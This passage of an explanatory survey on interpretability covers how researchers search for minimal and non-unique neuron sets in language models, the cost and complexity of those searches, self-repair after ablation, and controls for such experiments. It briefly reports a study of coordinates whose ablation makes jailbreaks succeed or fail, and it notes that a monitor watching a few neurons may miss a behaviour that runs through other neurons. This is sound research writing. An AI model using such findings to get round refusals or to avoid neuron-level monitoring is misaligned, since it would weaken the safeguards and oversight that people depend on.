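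The result also depends on the replacement value. In Yavuz's experiment on capitals, zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin, but resampling them barely changed it. Studies that use different replacement values can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same neurons are essential.

### Four kinds of minimality

Suppose a set of neurons passes if its faithfulness is at least 0.8. Neurons A, B and C together score 0.9, every pair scores 0.7 or less, and A alone scores 0.8. A researcher who removes one neuron at a time will stop at three, because every pair fails. But removing B and C together leaves A, which passes.

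This can happen when B and C cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three hidden units and an input *x* between 0 and 1. All three units compute *x*, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is also *x*. Removing any one unit changes the output to 0 or 2*x*, but removing the first two together leaves it unchanged.

They distinguish four kinds of minimal set, from weakest to strongest:

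- A quasi-minimal set passes the test and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail.
- A locally minimal set passes, and removing any single neuron makes it fail.
- A subset-minimal set passes, and none of its proper subsets does.
- A smallest set passes, and no set with fewer neurons passes, whichever neurons it contains.

Three more neurons make the differences visible. D has no effect, while E and F score 0.85 together and at most 0.5 separately.

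| Set | Score | Effect of removing neurons | Strongest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | Removing D changes nothing, but removing A makes the set fail | Quasi-minimal |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | Any single removal makes it fail, but removing B and C does not | Locally minimal |
| E, F | 0.85 | Every removal makes it fail | Subset-minimal |
| A | 0.80 | Nothing smaller passes | Smallest |

Whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on how we divide the model into units. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a circuit in which one component performs the task and two others always output −1 and +1. Ablating either constant component ruins the answer, so all three components look necessary. But if we treat the two constants as one unit, we can remove it without any loss. Splitting a model into finer parts can therefore make a wasteful circuit count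 as minimal. This is a concern for neuron-level searches because neurons are very fine parts.

### What each search costs

Greedy removal starts with all the candidate neurons and tries removing each one in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set still passes the test. One pass takes one test per candidate. But removing a later neuron may make an earlier one unnecessary, so the search repeats the pass until no more neurons can be removed. Binary search over a ranking takes far fewer tests but guarantees only a quasi-minimal set. Exhaustive enumeration tests every subset.

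| Search | Guaranteed result | Tests for 12 candidates | Tests for 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 4 | 8 |
| One pass of greedy removal | Meets a quasi-minimal set along the way | 12 | 200 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | Up to 78 | Up to 20,100 |
| Exhaustive enumeration | Smallest among the candidates | 4,096 | About 10⁶⁰ |

Each test may involve hundreds of prompts, but even with one prompt and 100 runs per second, testing every subset takes 41 seconds for 12 candidate neurons, about three hours for 20 and four months for 30.

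Enumeration finds the smallest set only among the candidates it starts with. Yavuz's 12 candidates were the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Including the second group allowed the search to consider neurons that are weak by themselves.

For a few hundred candidates, a reasonable compromise is to repeat greedy removal until it stops, then try removing every pair. With 200 neurons left, checking every pair takes 19,900 more tests. This would solve the A, B, C example, but it would miss three neurons that can be removed only together.

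All these searches test many sets and may select one that passes by luck, so researchers need to measure the final set again on new prompts, as with a cut-off.

### When greedy removal comes with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding neurons to a passing set never makes it fail, one pass of greedy removal always ends at a subset-minimal set. Suppose the final set contained a smaller passing set that left out one of its neurons, N. When the search tested removing N, every neuron in that smaller set was still present. By monotonicity, the test would have passed without N, and the search would have removed it.

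Without monotonicity, there is no such guarantee. The three-unit example belongs to an infinite family of networks in which greedy removal, repeated passes and binary search can all stop too early.

Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic, so Hadad and colleagues construct a stricter, monotonic test. The set's output must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full model's on every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. This must hold for every combination of replacement values that the ablated parts could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. A neuron added to the set keeps its real value, which was already one of the allowed replacements, so adding it cannot make the worst case worse.

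The proof also requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs occur on some single input. This condition is hard to meet because neurons that receive the same signals tend to vary together.

Even a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. Suppose a set passes whenever it contains A or both E and F. Greedy removal ends with E and F if it tries removing A first, but with A alone if it tries removing E first.

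Hadad and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set using blocking sets, which are groups whose removal makes the full model fail. If the test is monotonic, every sufficient set must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest group that does so is the smallest sufficient set. In this example, the blocking sets include {A, E} and {A, F}, and the smallest sufficient set is {A}. In practice, a researcher can search only for small blocking sets. The smallest group containing a member of each one found gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set, and if that group passes the test, it is a smallest sufficient set.

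The experiments used small image networks. The table compares greedy removal using a few sampled images with greedy removal using a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a region. Both methods set the ablated parts to zero. "Robust" circuits stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Task | Components in network | Average size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
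|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits were all robust and only slightly larger than the sampled ones, while the sampled searches took less than a second on average. The sampled circuits were smaller in large part because they left out components that mattered only on nearby images.

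In a separate experiment on the digit network, the researchers used the full monotonic test and searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, greedy removal reached this bound, so it had found a smallest set.

These guarantees don't yet extend to large language models, because current verifiers can't handle them. The main lesson for language models is that, when researchers use ordinary faithfulness scores, removing neurons until no more can go establishes only local minimality.

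### Why no fast method is likely

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. They analysed multilayer perceptrons, which have layers of neurons but no attention.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most *k* neurons that reproduce the output on one input, with all others at zero | NP-complete |
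| Find at most *k* neurons that do so on every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose patched values give a target output on a given list of inputs | NP-complete |
| Count the sufficient sets for one input | #P-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal set for one input | Polynomial time |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time |

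For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The second problem is probably harder, because even checking an answer requires showing that no possible input is a counterexample. A circuit that looks faithful on a test set may therefore fail on other inputs, and there is probably no quick way to rule this out.

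The search remains hard even in shallow networks. Accepting an approximate answer does not make it easy either, since under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal set when its size does not matter. They also strengthen a result from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) by showing that finding a few input features that fix a network's decision remains hard even with one hidden layer.

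The last two rows of the table may help explain why researchers have published many lists of responsive neurons but few sets proved to be smallest. Adolfi and colleagues similarly note that a popular method, which removes one component at a time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems because it runs in polynomial time, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These results describe the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete versions of the problem into logical formulas, for which good solvers exist. Or they can keep the number of candidates small enough that exponential growth matters little, as with Yavuz's 12 neurons.

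### WASD: fixing a few units so that the output stays the same

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, use a fourth meaning of sufficiency. They call a set sufficient if fixing its activations at chosen values keeps the model's next token the same in at least 90 per cent of altered versions of the prompt. The rest of the model runs normally. Their search works as follows:

1. Make altered versions of the prompt by deleting or replacing words.
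2. For each version, use a tool called Circuit Tracer to record every unit's activation and its contribution to the output.
3. For each unit, multiply its highest recorded activation by 6.5. This is the value at which the search will fix it.
4. Go through the units from the highest average contribution to the lowest. Keep a unit only if fixing it makes the output more stable, and stop at 90 per cent.
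5. Try to remove each unit in turn, and drop it if the set still reaches 90 per cent.

Circuit Tracer replaces parts of Gemma with components trained to imitate them, and the search chooses among the units of those components, not among Gemma's own neurons.

Yu and colleagues tested the method in Gemma-2-2B on 1,820 sentences from SST-2, where the model judges sentiment, and on 2,191 prompts from CounterFact. For comparison, they fixed the units with the highest contributions, using multipliers tuned separately for groups of three, five and ten.

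| Units fixed | Output unchanged, SST-2 | Output unchanged, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 by contribution | 46% | 48% |
| Top 5 by contribution | 41% | 49% |
| Top 10 by contribution | 31% | 50% |
| Set found by WASD | 92% | 93% |

The WASD sets averaged only 1.5 units on SST-2 and 2.8 on CounterFact. This is good evidence that a high contribution doesn't make a unit sufficient. On SST-2, fixing more of the top-ranked units even made the output less stable. The comparison favours WASD, though, because its search selects units for stability, while the baseline takes them from the ranking.

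With a multiplier of 6.5, a unit that never exceeds 2 in the recorded runs would be fixed at up to 13. Fixing it at that value may produce the right token even if the unit normally contributes little. The sets are therefore better evidence about how to control the model than about how the unedited model reaches its answer.

A second experiment directly tested whether fixing units could control the output language. The researchers searched for units that kept the output in Chinese on Chinese prompts, then fixed those units while the model completed English prompts. The model switched to Chinese 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent with in-context prompting and 14.8 per cent when they fixed units chosen by contribution.

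The search can still miss smaller sets, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Step 4 rejects any unit that doesn't help when added to the current set, so it can discard two units that help only when added together. Step 5 has the same weakness as other greedy removal methods, although this matters less for sets of one or two units.

### MechaRule: ablating whole groups first

WASD uses a ranking to decide which units to try first. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) introduces MechaRule, which ablates units in groups to avoid testing every unit. If ablating a group changes too few answers, the search discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, until only single units remain.

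If *k* of *N* candidates have strong effects, the number of tests grows roughly as *k* log₂(*N*/*k*) + *k* under ideal conditions. For 38 such candidates among 43,008, that is about 420 tests, compared with 43,008 if each candidate is tested separately. In an experiment of about this size, MechaRule took about 1,130 tests.

Sovrano and colleagues studied arithmetic and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give a harmful answer it should refuse. They looked for coordinates of an MLP layer's output where replacing the coordinate with its average changed at least 20 per cent of a model's answers. This output has no privileged basis, so the results may not carry over to hidden neurons.

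The shortcut works when a group's effect is at least as large as that of its strongest member. In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, for example, ablating a group of 475 coordinates reduced accuracy to 1 per cent or less on sums the model had answered correctly. Ablating just one of those coordinates reduced it to 3 per cent or less, so the search could follow the large effect down to that coordinate.

For five combinations of model and task, the researchers also ablated every candidate separately. MechaRule found 791 of the 1,198 coordinates that this exhaustive search found, using 2.14 per cent as many ablations. Its success depended heavily on the direction of the change.

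| Change caused by ablation | Found by MechaRule | Found among those changing at least half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer becomes wrong, or jailbreak fails | 766 of 972 | 121 of 121 |
| Wrong answer becomes correct, or jailbreak succeeds | 25 of 226 | 8 of 12 |

In the second direction, effects are often not monotonic. Ablating one coordinate may correct a wrong sum, while ablating it along with 199 others may leave the model unable to do sums at all. The answer stays wrong, so the group appears to have no effect and the search discards it. Sovrano and colleagues prove that MechaRule is unlikely to miss a strong coordinate if every group containing one also has a strong effect, but the second row shows how badly it can perform when that condition fails.

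MechaRule finds units that are necessary in the sense that ablating one changes some answers. Sovrano and colleagues state that this is not evidence of "sufficiency, uniqueness, or minimality". MechaRule also searches each layer separately, so it would miss groups spread across layers, such as the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word after "an". A researcher who wants a sufficient set could use MechaRule to find some candidates, but would need another method to find neurons that can replace one another.

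## Whether other neurons could do the same job

A search for a minimal set finds one set that passes the test, but other sets may pass too. Suppose a model gives its usual answer whenever at least two of neurons A, B and C are active. Then A and B form a minimal set, as do A and C, and B and C, and no neuron belongs to all three sets. If the model needed any 4 of 12 interchangeable neurons, there would be 495 minimal sets, and a search that reported one of them would not show that the other 494 exist.

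### Eighteen Lion King neurons

This question came up over a demonstration in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), which argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are building blocks that people can understand. In the demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. An attribution graph, which maps how a model's components influence one another on a single prompt, pointed to 18 "Lion King" neurons. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

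The comparison makes it unlikely that an arbitrary set of 18 neurons from those layers would have had the same effect. But five of the 18 might have been enough, and so might a completely different group. Yavuz notes that the public write-up doesn't explain how Cammarata chose the number 18, which value replaced the activations, or what smaller subsets of the 18 do.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

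To study such questions, Yavuz used groups of neurons small enough to test completely. The question about Simba's father, where four to eight neurons could change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", was one of 20 two-step questions. Each leads from a subject through a "bridge" to an answer, such as from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. The three small models could supply nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. They often gave the bridge instead, the same error that Cammarata's intervention produced.

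Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly and for which the answer's logit was at least 1 higher than the bridge's. For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons, replacing each subset's activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the bridge. The answer counts as flipped if the bridge ends up with the higher logit.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
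|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping set, range | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping set, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

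The flip never required all 12 neurons, and in 8 of the 28 flipped cases a single neuron was enough. The last row shows the number of questions where two minimal flipping sets had no neuron in common. On those questions, none of the 12 neurons is necessary for the flip.

These counts may be too low, because the search covered only the 12 candidates. On the other hand, Yavuz identified the disjoint sets from their logits and didn't check what the models wrote when only those sets were patched. On the Lion King question, the four small sets that Yavuz did check this way in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

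The selected neurons' effect was largely specific to their own question. When Yavuz reworded a question, the subsets ranked almost the same by effectiveness, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On a different question, the same 12 neurons typically removed only 9 to 18 per cent of the margin. The disjoint sets are therefore alternatives for one particular question, rather than neurons that would disrupt any answer equally.

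### Why a narrow lead makes alternatives common

Disjoint sets were much more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. In the other nine confident cases, any two flipping sets shared at least one neuron.

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, overturning a margin of 2.2 takes five neurons, and two separate groups of five fit into 12. Overturning a margin of 4.2 takes nine, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so whether an alternative set exists depends partly on how far ahead the original answer was.

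Some of the neurons probably also duplicate part of one another's effect, because adding up their separate effects doesn't seem to explain all of the disjoint sets. If the effects added up, two disjoint sets could each overturn the margin only if the full group had an effect of more than twice the margin, unless other members pushed the opposite way. In Llama and Gemma, the full group's median effect was 1.89 and 1.82 times the margin, yet well over half of the questions had disjoint flipping sets. Such duplication fits another of Yavuz's results, that subsets typically had about 20 per cent less effect than the sum of their members' separate effects.

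The link with confidence is exploratory. Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and the confident cases involve different questions from the uncertain ones, so something else about the questions could explain the link. The models also differ, with Qwen having the largest margins and the fewest disjoint sets.

### Interchangeable neurons after "an"

The same kind of substitution occurs in a common grammatical task, with the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word after "an". An automated search through millions of prompts had found these neurons. To test how widely they matter, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group seemed important for those prompts. They used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions before and after ablating the group.

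Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. In a second test, the researchers kept the six and four others, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The four others rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20 per cent of prompts. The median divergence in this test was 0.053, and the probability of the model's top word changed by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.42 when they zeroed the six. Zeroing the six had little effect on a few prompts, such as those with common expressions like "to give you an example", where the model could apparently predict the next word in other ways.

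As a group, the six neurons are necessary on most such prompts, and sufficient within their layers, but removing any one of them barely affects the prediction. Testing all 64 subsets on 100 prompts shows how few of the six have to remain. Each row below gives the average divergence when only the listed neurons and the four spared ones are active in the six layers.

| Members of the group kept | Average KL divergence |
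|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

If the test allows a divergence of up to 0.5, the neuron in layer 14 fails alone but passes when paired with any one of four of the other five neurons. The pair in layers 5 and 12 also passes, and it has no neuron in common with at least two of the pairs that include layer 14. A researcher who shrank the group to a minimal set could therefore report either of two completely different pairs, depending on the order of removal. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

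The group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe", works differently. It has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27. Removing one particular neuron in layer 23 ruins the prediction even if the other six remain, so they can't replace it. But the test had already switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, and one of those might be able to replace it in the intact model.

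### Self-repair after an ablation

In the "an" group, several neurons contribute to the same prediction even when nothing is ablated. A model's later layers may also compute something different after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer while a language model was recalling facts, another compensated for the loss.

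Suppose the logit difference is 4.0. Component A contributes 3.0 of this, and component B, in a later layer, contributes 0.2. When a researcher ablates A, B receives a different input and its contribution rises to 2.2.

| Intervention | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 |
| Ablate A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Ablate B | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Ablate both | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its original value | 1.0 | 3.0 |

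Ablating A alone understates its contribution by two thirds, and ablating B alone makes B look almost irrelevant. The separate drops add up to 1.2, but ablating both together produces a drop of 3.2. As the last row shows, a researcher can detect the repair by holding later components at their original values. If the drop becomes much larger, those components were compensating.

McGrath and colleagues found that models can compensate for an ablated layer even when trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so forces it to cope with missing parts. They also found that ablating one layer affected only a small number of later layers, so the compensation doesn't involve the whole network.

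Experiments also revealed a related effect in late MLP layers, which reduce the logit of the most likely token. Suppose earlier layers raise a token's logit by 6.0 and a late layer subtracts a third of that, leaving 4.0. If a researcher removes a neuron that contributed 1.5 to the 6.0, the late layer subtracts only 1.5 instead of 2.0, leaving 3.0. The logit falls by 1.0 instead of 1.5, even though no backup has become active.

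The other five neurons in the "an" group are all in layers before 14, and ablating the layer 14 neuron affects only the last token position, so their activations don't change. Self-repair therefore can't explain why they can replace it. Their combined contribution must already have been enough, perhaps with some contribution from layers after 14. If the ablated neuron is early in the network, however, later neurons in its group could both contribute normally and compensate for its loss. Comparing their activations before and after the ablation would show how much is normal contribution and how much is compensation.

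Both effects mean that a small drop after a single ablation is weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. They also affect greedy removal. A neuron may look dispensable only because another one replaces it, and removing the first makes the second essential. The final set then contains whichever neuron the search tested later, which is little evidence of which one the intact model relies on more.

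### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

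The researchers then tried to explain each circuit by assigning its neurons logical operations such as AND and OR. These can be combined into XOR in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". On average, 536 different assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did no better. With only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

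Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the data can determine a single answer. Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added, since the count wasn't limited to minimal circuits. But the researchers report that preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different account.

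The implications for language models are unclear. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on up to four functions at once, the number fell. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so its size could raise the number of interpretations while its range of tasks lowers it. The researchers accept that their result may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

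### Two circuits with 4 per cent overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in a real language model, mainly GPT-2 on indirect object identification. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. They ran a search that learns which connections to keep, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. To test a circuit, they set all other connections to zero and checked whether the model still preferred the correct name.

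Two circuits found this way had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was right every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appeared in either one. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks. After 20 searches on the indirect-object task, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

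There is a mathematical reason to expect such alternatives. If each connection adds its own amount to the output, two circuits behave alike whenever their contributions have nearly the same sum. There are far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums. For example, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 neurons from 40. If each neuron adds between 0 and 1 to a logit, every total lies between 0 and 20. Dividing that range into intervals of 0.001 gives 20,000 intervals, with an average of almost 7 million choices in each. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind, assuming that the model is roughly linear near the prompts in question.

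### What the different circuits share

The connections shared by all 20 circuits are few but important. If the overlap were due to chance, essentially no connection would appear in all 20, since each circuit contains only about 3 per cent of the model's connections. When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 shared connections alone, the model still chose the correct name more than 90 per cent of the time. With just three of them, it did so 86.7 per cent of the time. These three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. Removing them from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names.

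Chen and colleagues say that even these three connections are not an essential core. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, so single ablations alone would have been misleading. The three connections lie on one path, which a single removal already breaks, so they must also matter through other routes.

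When they banned all three connections, the search could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But it succeeded when they ran it separately on prompts with the recipient's name first and prompts with that name second. Whether the task has an essential core therefore depends on whether the two word orders count as one task.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from the Hydra effect, arguing that their circuits are active together in normal operation, whereas a backup takes over only after damage. But one of their measurements casts doubt on the circuits' independence. When they removed the first circuit of the pair, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit could do the task independently, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 connections it shared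 with the first are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what is left. The importance of the three-link path favours the first explanation.

Overlap also depends on how strict the test is. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent under the looser test and 34 per cent under the stricter one. Far fewer circuits can reproduce all of the model's predictions than can put one name ahead of another.

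These experiments provide little evidence about individual neurons, because a connection to an MLP layer carries the input or output of all the layer's neurons together. Two circuits could use different connections and still depend on the same few neurons. Yavuz and Shilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence, but only for groups of 12 neurons or fewer.

### Is a non-unique set still useful?

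One can argue that uniqueness doesn't matter if researchers can use the neurons to predict or change what the model does. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and point to an earlier dispute over distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used to find the subspace for addition. In 2023, critics argued that the method's edits could activate pathways that are normally inactive, and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied, in part, that researchers could still use the resulting explanations to predict and manipulate the model.

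The reply works well for steering. Someone who wants a model to say "Simba" needs only one set of neurons that reliably produces it, and it doesn't matter if a second set exists. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods, which doesn't require those neurons to be the only suitable ones. Yavuz likewise calls neuron groups "useful handles on model behaviour", but insists that researchers have to measure how a group works internally.

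The reply is much weaker when the goal is to remove a behaviour. If two disjoint sets of neurons can each produce a fact, the model can still produce it after one set is deleted. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that researchers usually have to alter many neurons before the model answers incorrectly. Most of these neurons represent ideas related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it, but has to trace more than one path. A monitor that watches a few neurons for signs of a behaviour may also miss it, because the model may produce the behaviour through other neurons.

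It also fails as a defence of the claim that a model gave an answer *because of* certain neurons. A successful intervention on 18 neurons shows that changing them is enough to change the answer. If another group would have worked equally well, the search determined which of the two was found. For small groups, Yavuz recommends reporting how many neurons the sufficient subsets contain, along with the model's original margin. With 200 candidates, nobody can test every subset, but a researcher can exclude the neurons already found and search again, much as Chen and colleagues did with connections. If the second search succeeds, the first set wasn't unique. A failure is only weak evidence of uniqueness, because the search may have missed an alternative.

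## Checking that the neurons are specific to the behaviour and the result is stable

Ranking a large number of neurons by their effect on the output will produce a top group with a big combined effect, even if none of its members has a special role. Suppose each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons changes a logit difference by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 200 neurons that raise it most would together add about 7.2, while 200 neurons chosen at random would typically change it by only 0.14.

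Showing that the selected neurons have a larger effect than random ones therefore doesn't answer the objection, because any ranking that works at all guarantees that result. The effect of the 200 neurons in this example is real, but nothing yet suggests that they form a mechanism for the behaviour. Better evidence comes from tests that the neurons could fail despite ranking highly, such as whether they respond to the content of the prompt and whether the model can still do unrelated tasks without them.

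### Twelve neurons that carry a constant signal

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows that a group of neurons can pass many checks without carrying any information about the question. Each prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B three worked examples and then a two-option question, such as a choice between "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21, mainly by the effect of zeroing each one at the last token.

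The evidence for these 12 neurons was strong by the usual standards. Zeroing them lowered the margin between the two letters by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers did nothing. The separate effects of the original 12 added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and no pair interacted noticeably. When Yavuz reworded the questions, the ranking of subsets of the 12 by effect stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin by 24 per cent, and zeroing random neurons again made almost no difference.

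Yavuz then replaced the activations with other values instead of zero.

| Replacement for the 12 activations | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |

The activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing a typical neuron therefore changed its activation about 20 times as much as replacing it with that average. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, replacement with the average should alter the margin by about 1 per cent, which fits the table.

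The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions, and it remained the strongest when Yavuz swapped the two options. A signal that is the same whether the answer is A or B contains no information about which letter to choose, so the neuron more likely strengthens a preference that other parts of the model have computed.

The zero-ablation result is correct here, since the margin does depend on this signal. But zero ablation measures how much the model relies on a neuron having its usual value, and researchers often take the result as evidence that the neuron holds the relevant information. Selecting neurons by zeroing them, or by activation times gradient, also favours neurons with large constant activations. A score based on the difference between two prompts would be almost zero for these neurons.

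The same swap had a very different result on Yavuz's two-step questions, such as the one about Simba's father. Yavuz had selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B by zeroing them. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and giving them values from a different question lowered it by a median of 1.37 times, so these neurons do depend on the question.

### Controls, roughly from weakest to strongest

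Comparison with **random neurons from the same layers** tests whether any equally extensive damage would have the same effect. Even ten random draws leave a lot of uncertainty. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) compared a neuron that could switch a model's output to Chinese with ten random neurons from its layer. None of the ten could, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate ran from 0 to 28 per cent. By the same formula, it would take 73 failures and no successes to bring the upper limit down to 5 per cent.

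In some layers, comparison with a random group is a very weak test. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing any five attention heads from the first layer did serious damage, so even heads that matter to the task are hard to distinguish from a random group there.

Moving **random neurons by the same amount** tests whether any equally large change would have the same effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations set one of seven languages apart. Replacing those activations with their average over the other languages moved them by about two standard deviations and raised the prediction loss on the target language by 1.20 on average. Moving the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same amount raised the loss by only 0.013 on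 the target language, and by just as much on the other languages.

It also helps to choose control units that are active about as often as the units being tested, since ablating a unit that is rarely active usually has little effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did this for 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to self-correction. Ablating them reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, whereas ablating matched random features gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, not a significant change from 3.8.

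Replacing the selected neurons' activations with **values from other prompts** tests what those neurons carry, which a comparison with random neurons cannot show. This control exposed the constant signal in Yavuz's experiment. The other prompts should have the same format but different content, because changing the format could alter the neurons' activations for unrelated reasons.

**Rephrasing** the prompt tests whether the effect depends on the exact wording. A constant signal can pass easily, as Yavuz's neurons did, so failing is more informative than passing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports clear failures in GPT-2 Small. The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, which followed several sentence patterns. The patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped considerably within each group but barely overlapped between groups.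 In one case, patching a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

Testing on unrelated tasks shows whether zeroing the neurons has side effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, they ranked the neurons on each of 1,000 examples and kept those in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. Zeroing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did, depending on the scoring method. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Indirect object identification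 was the exception among the neuron sets, because zeroing the task's own neurons left its accuracy unchanged.

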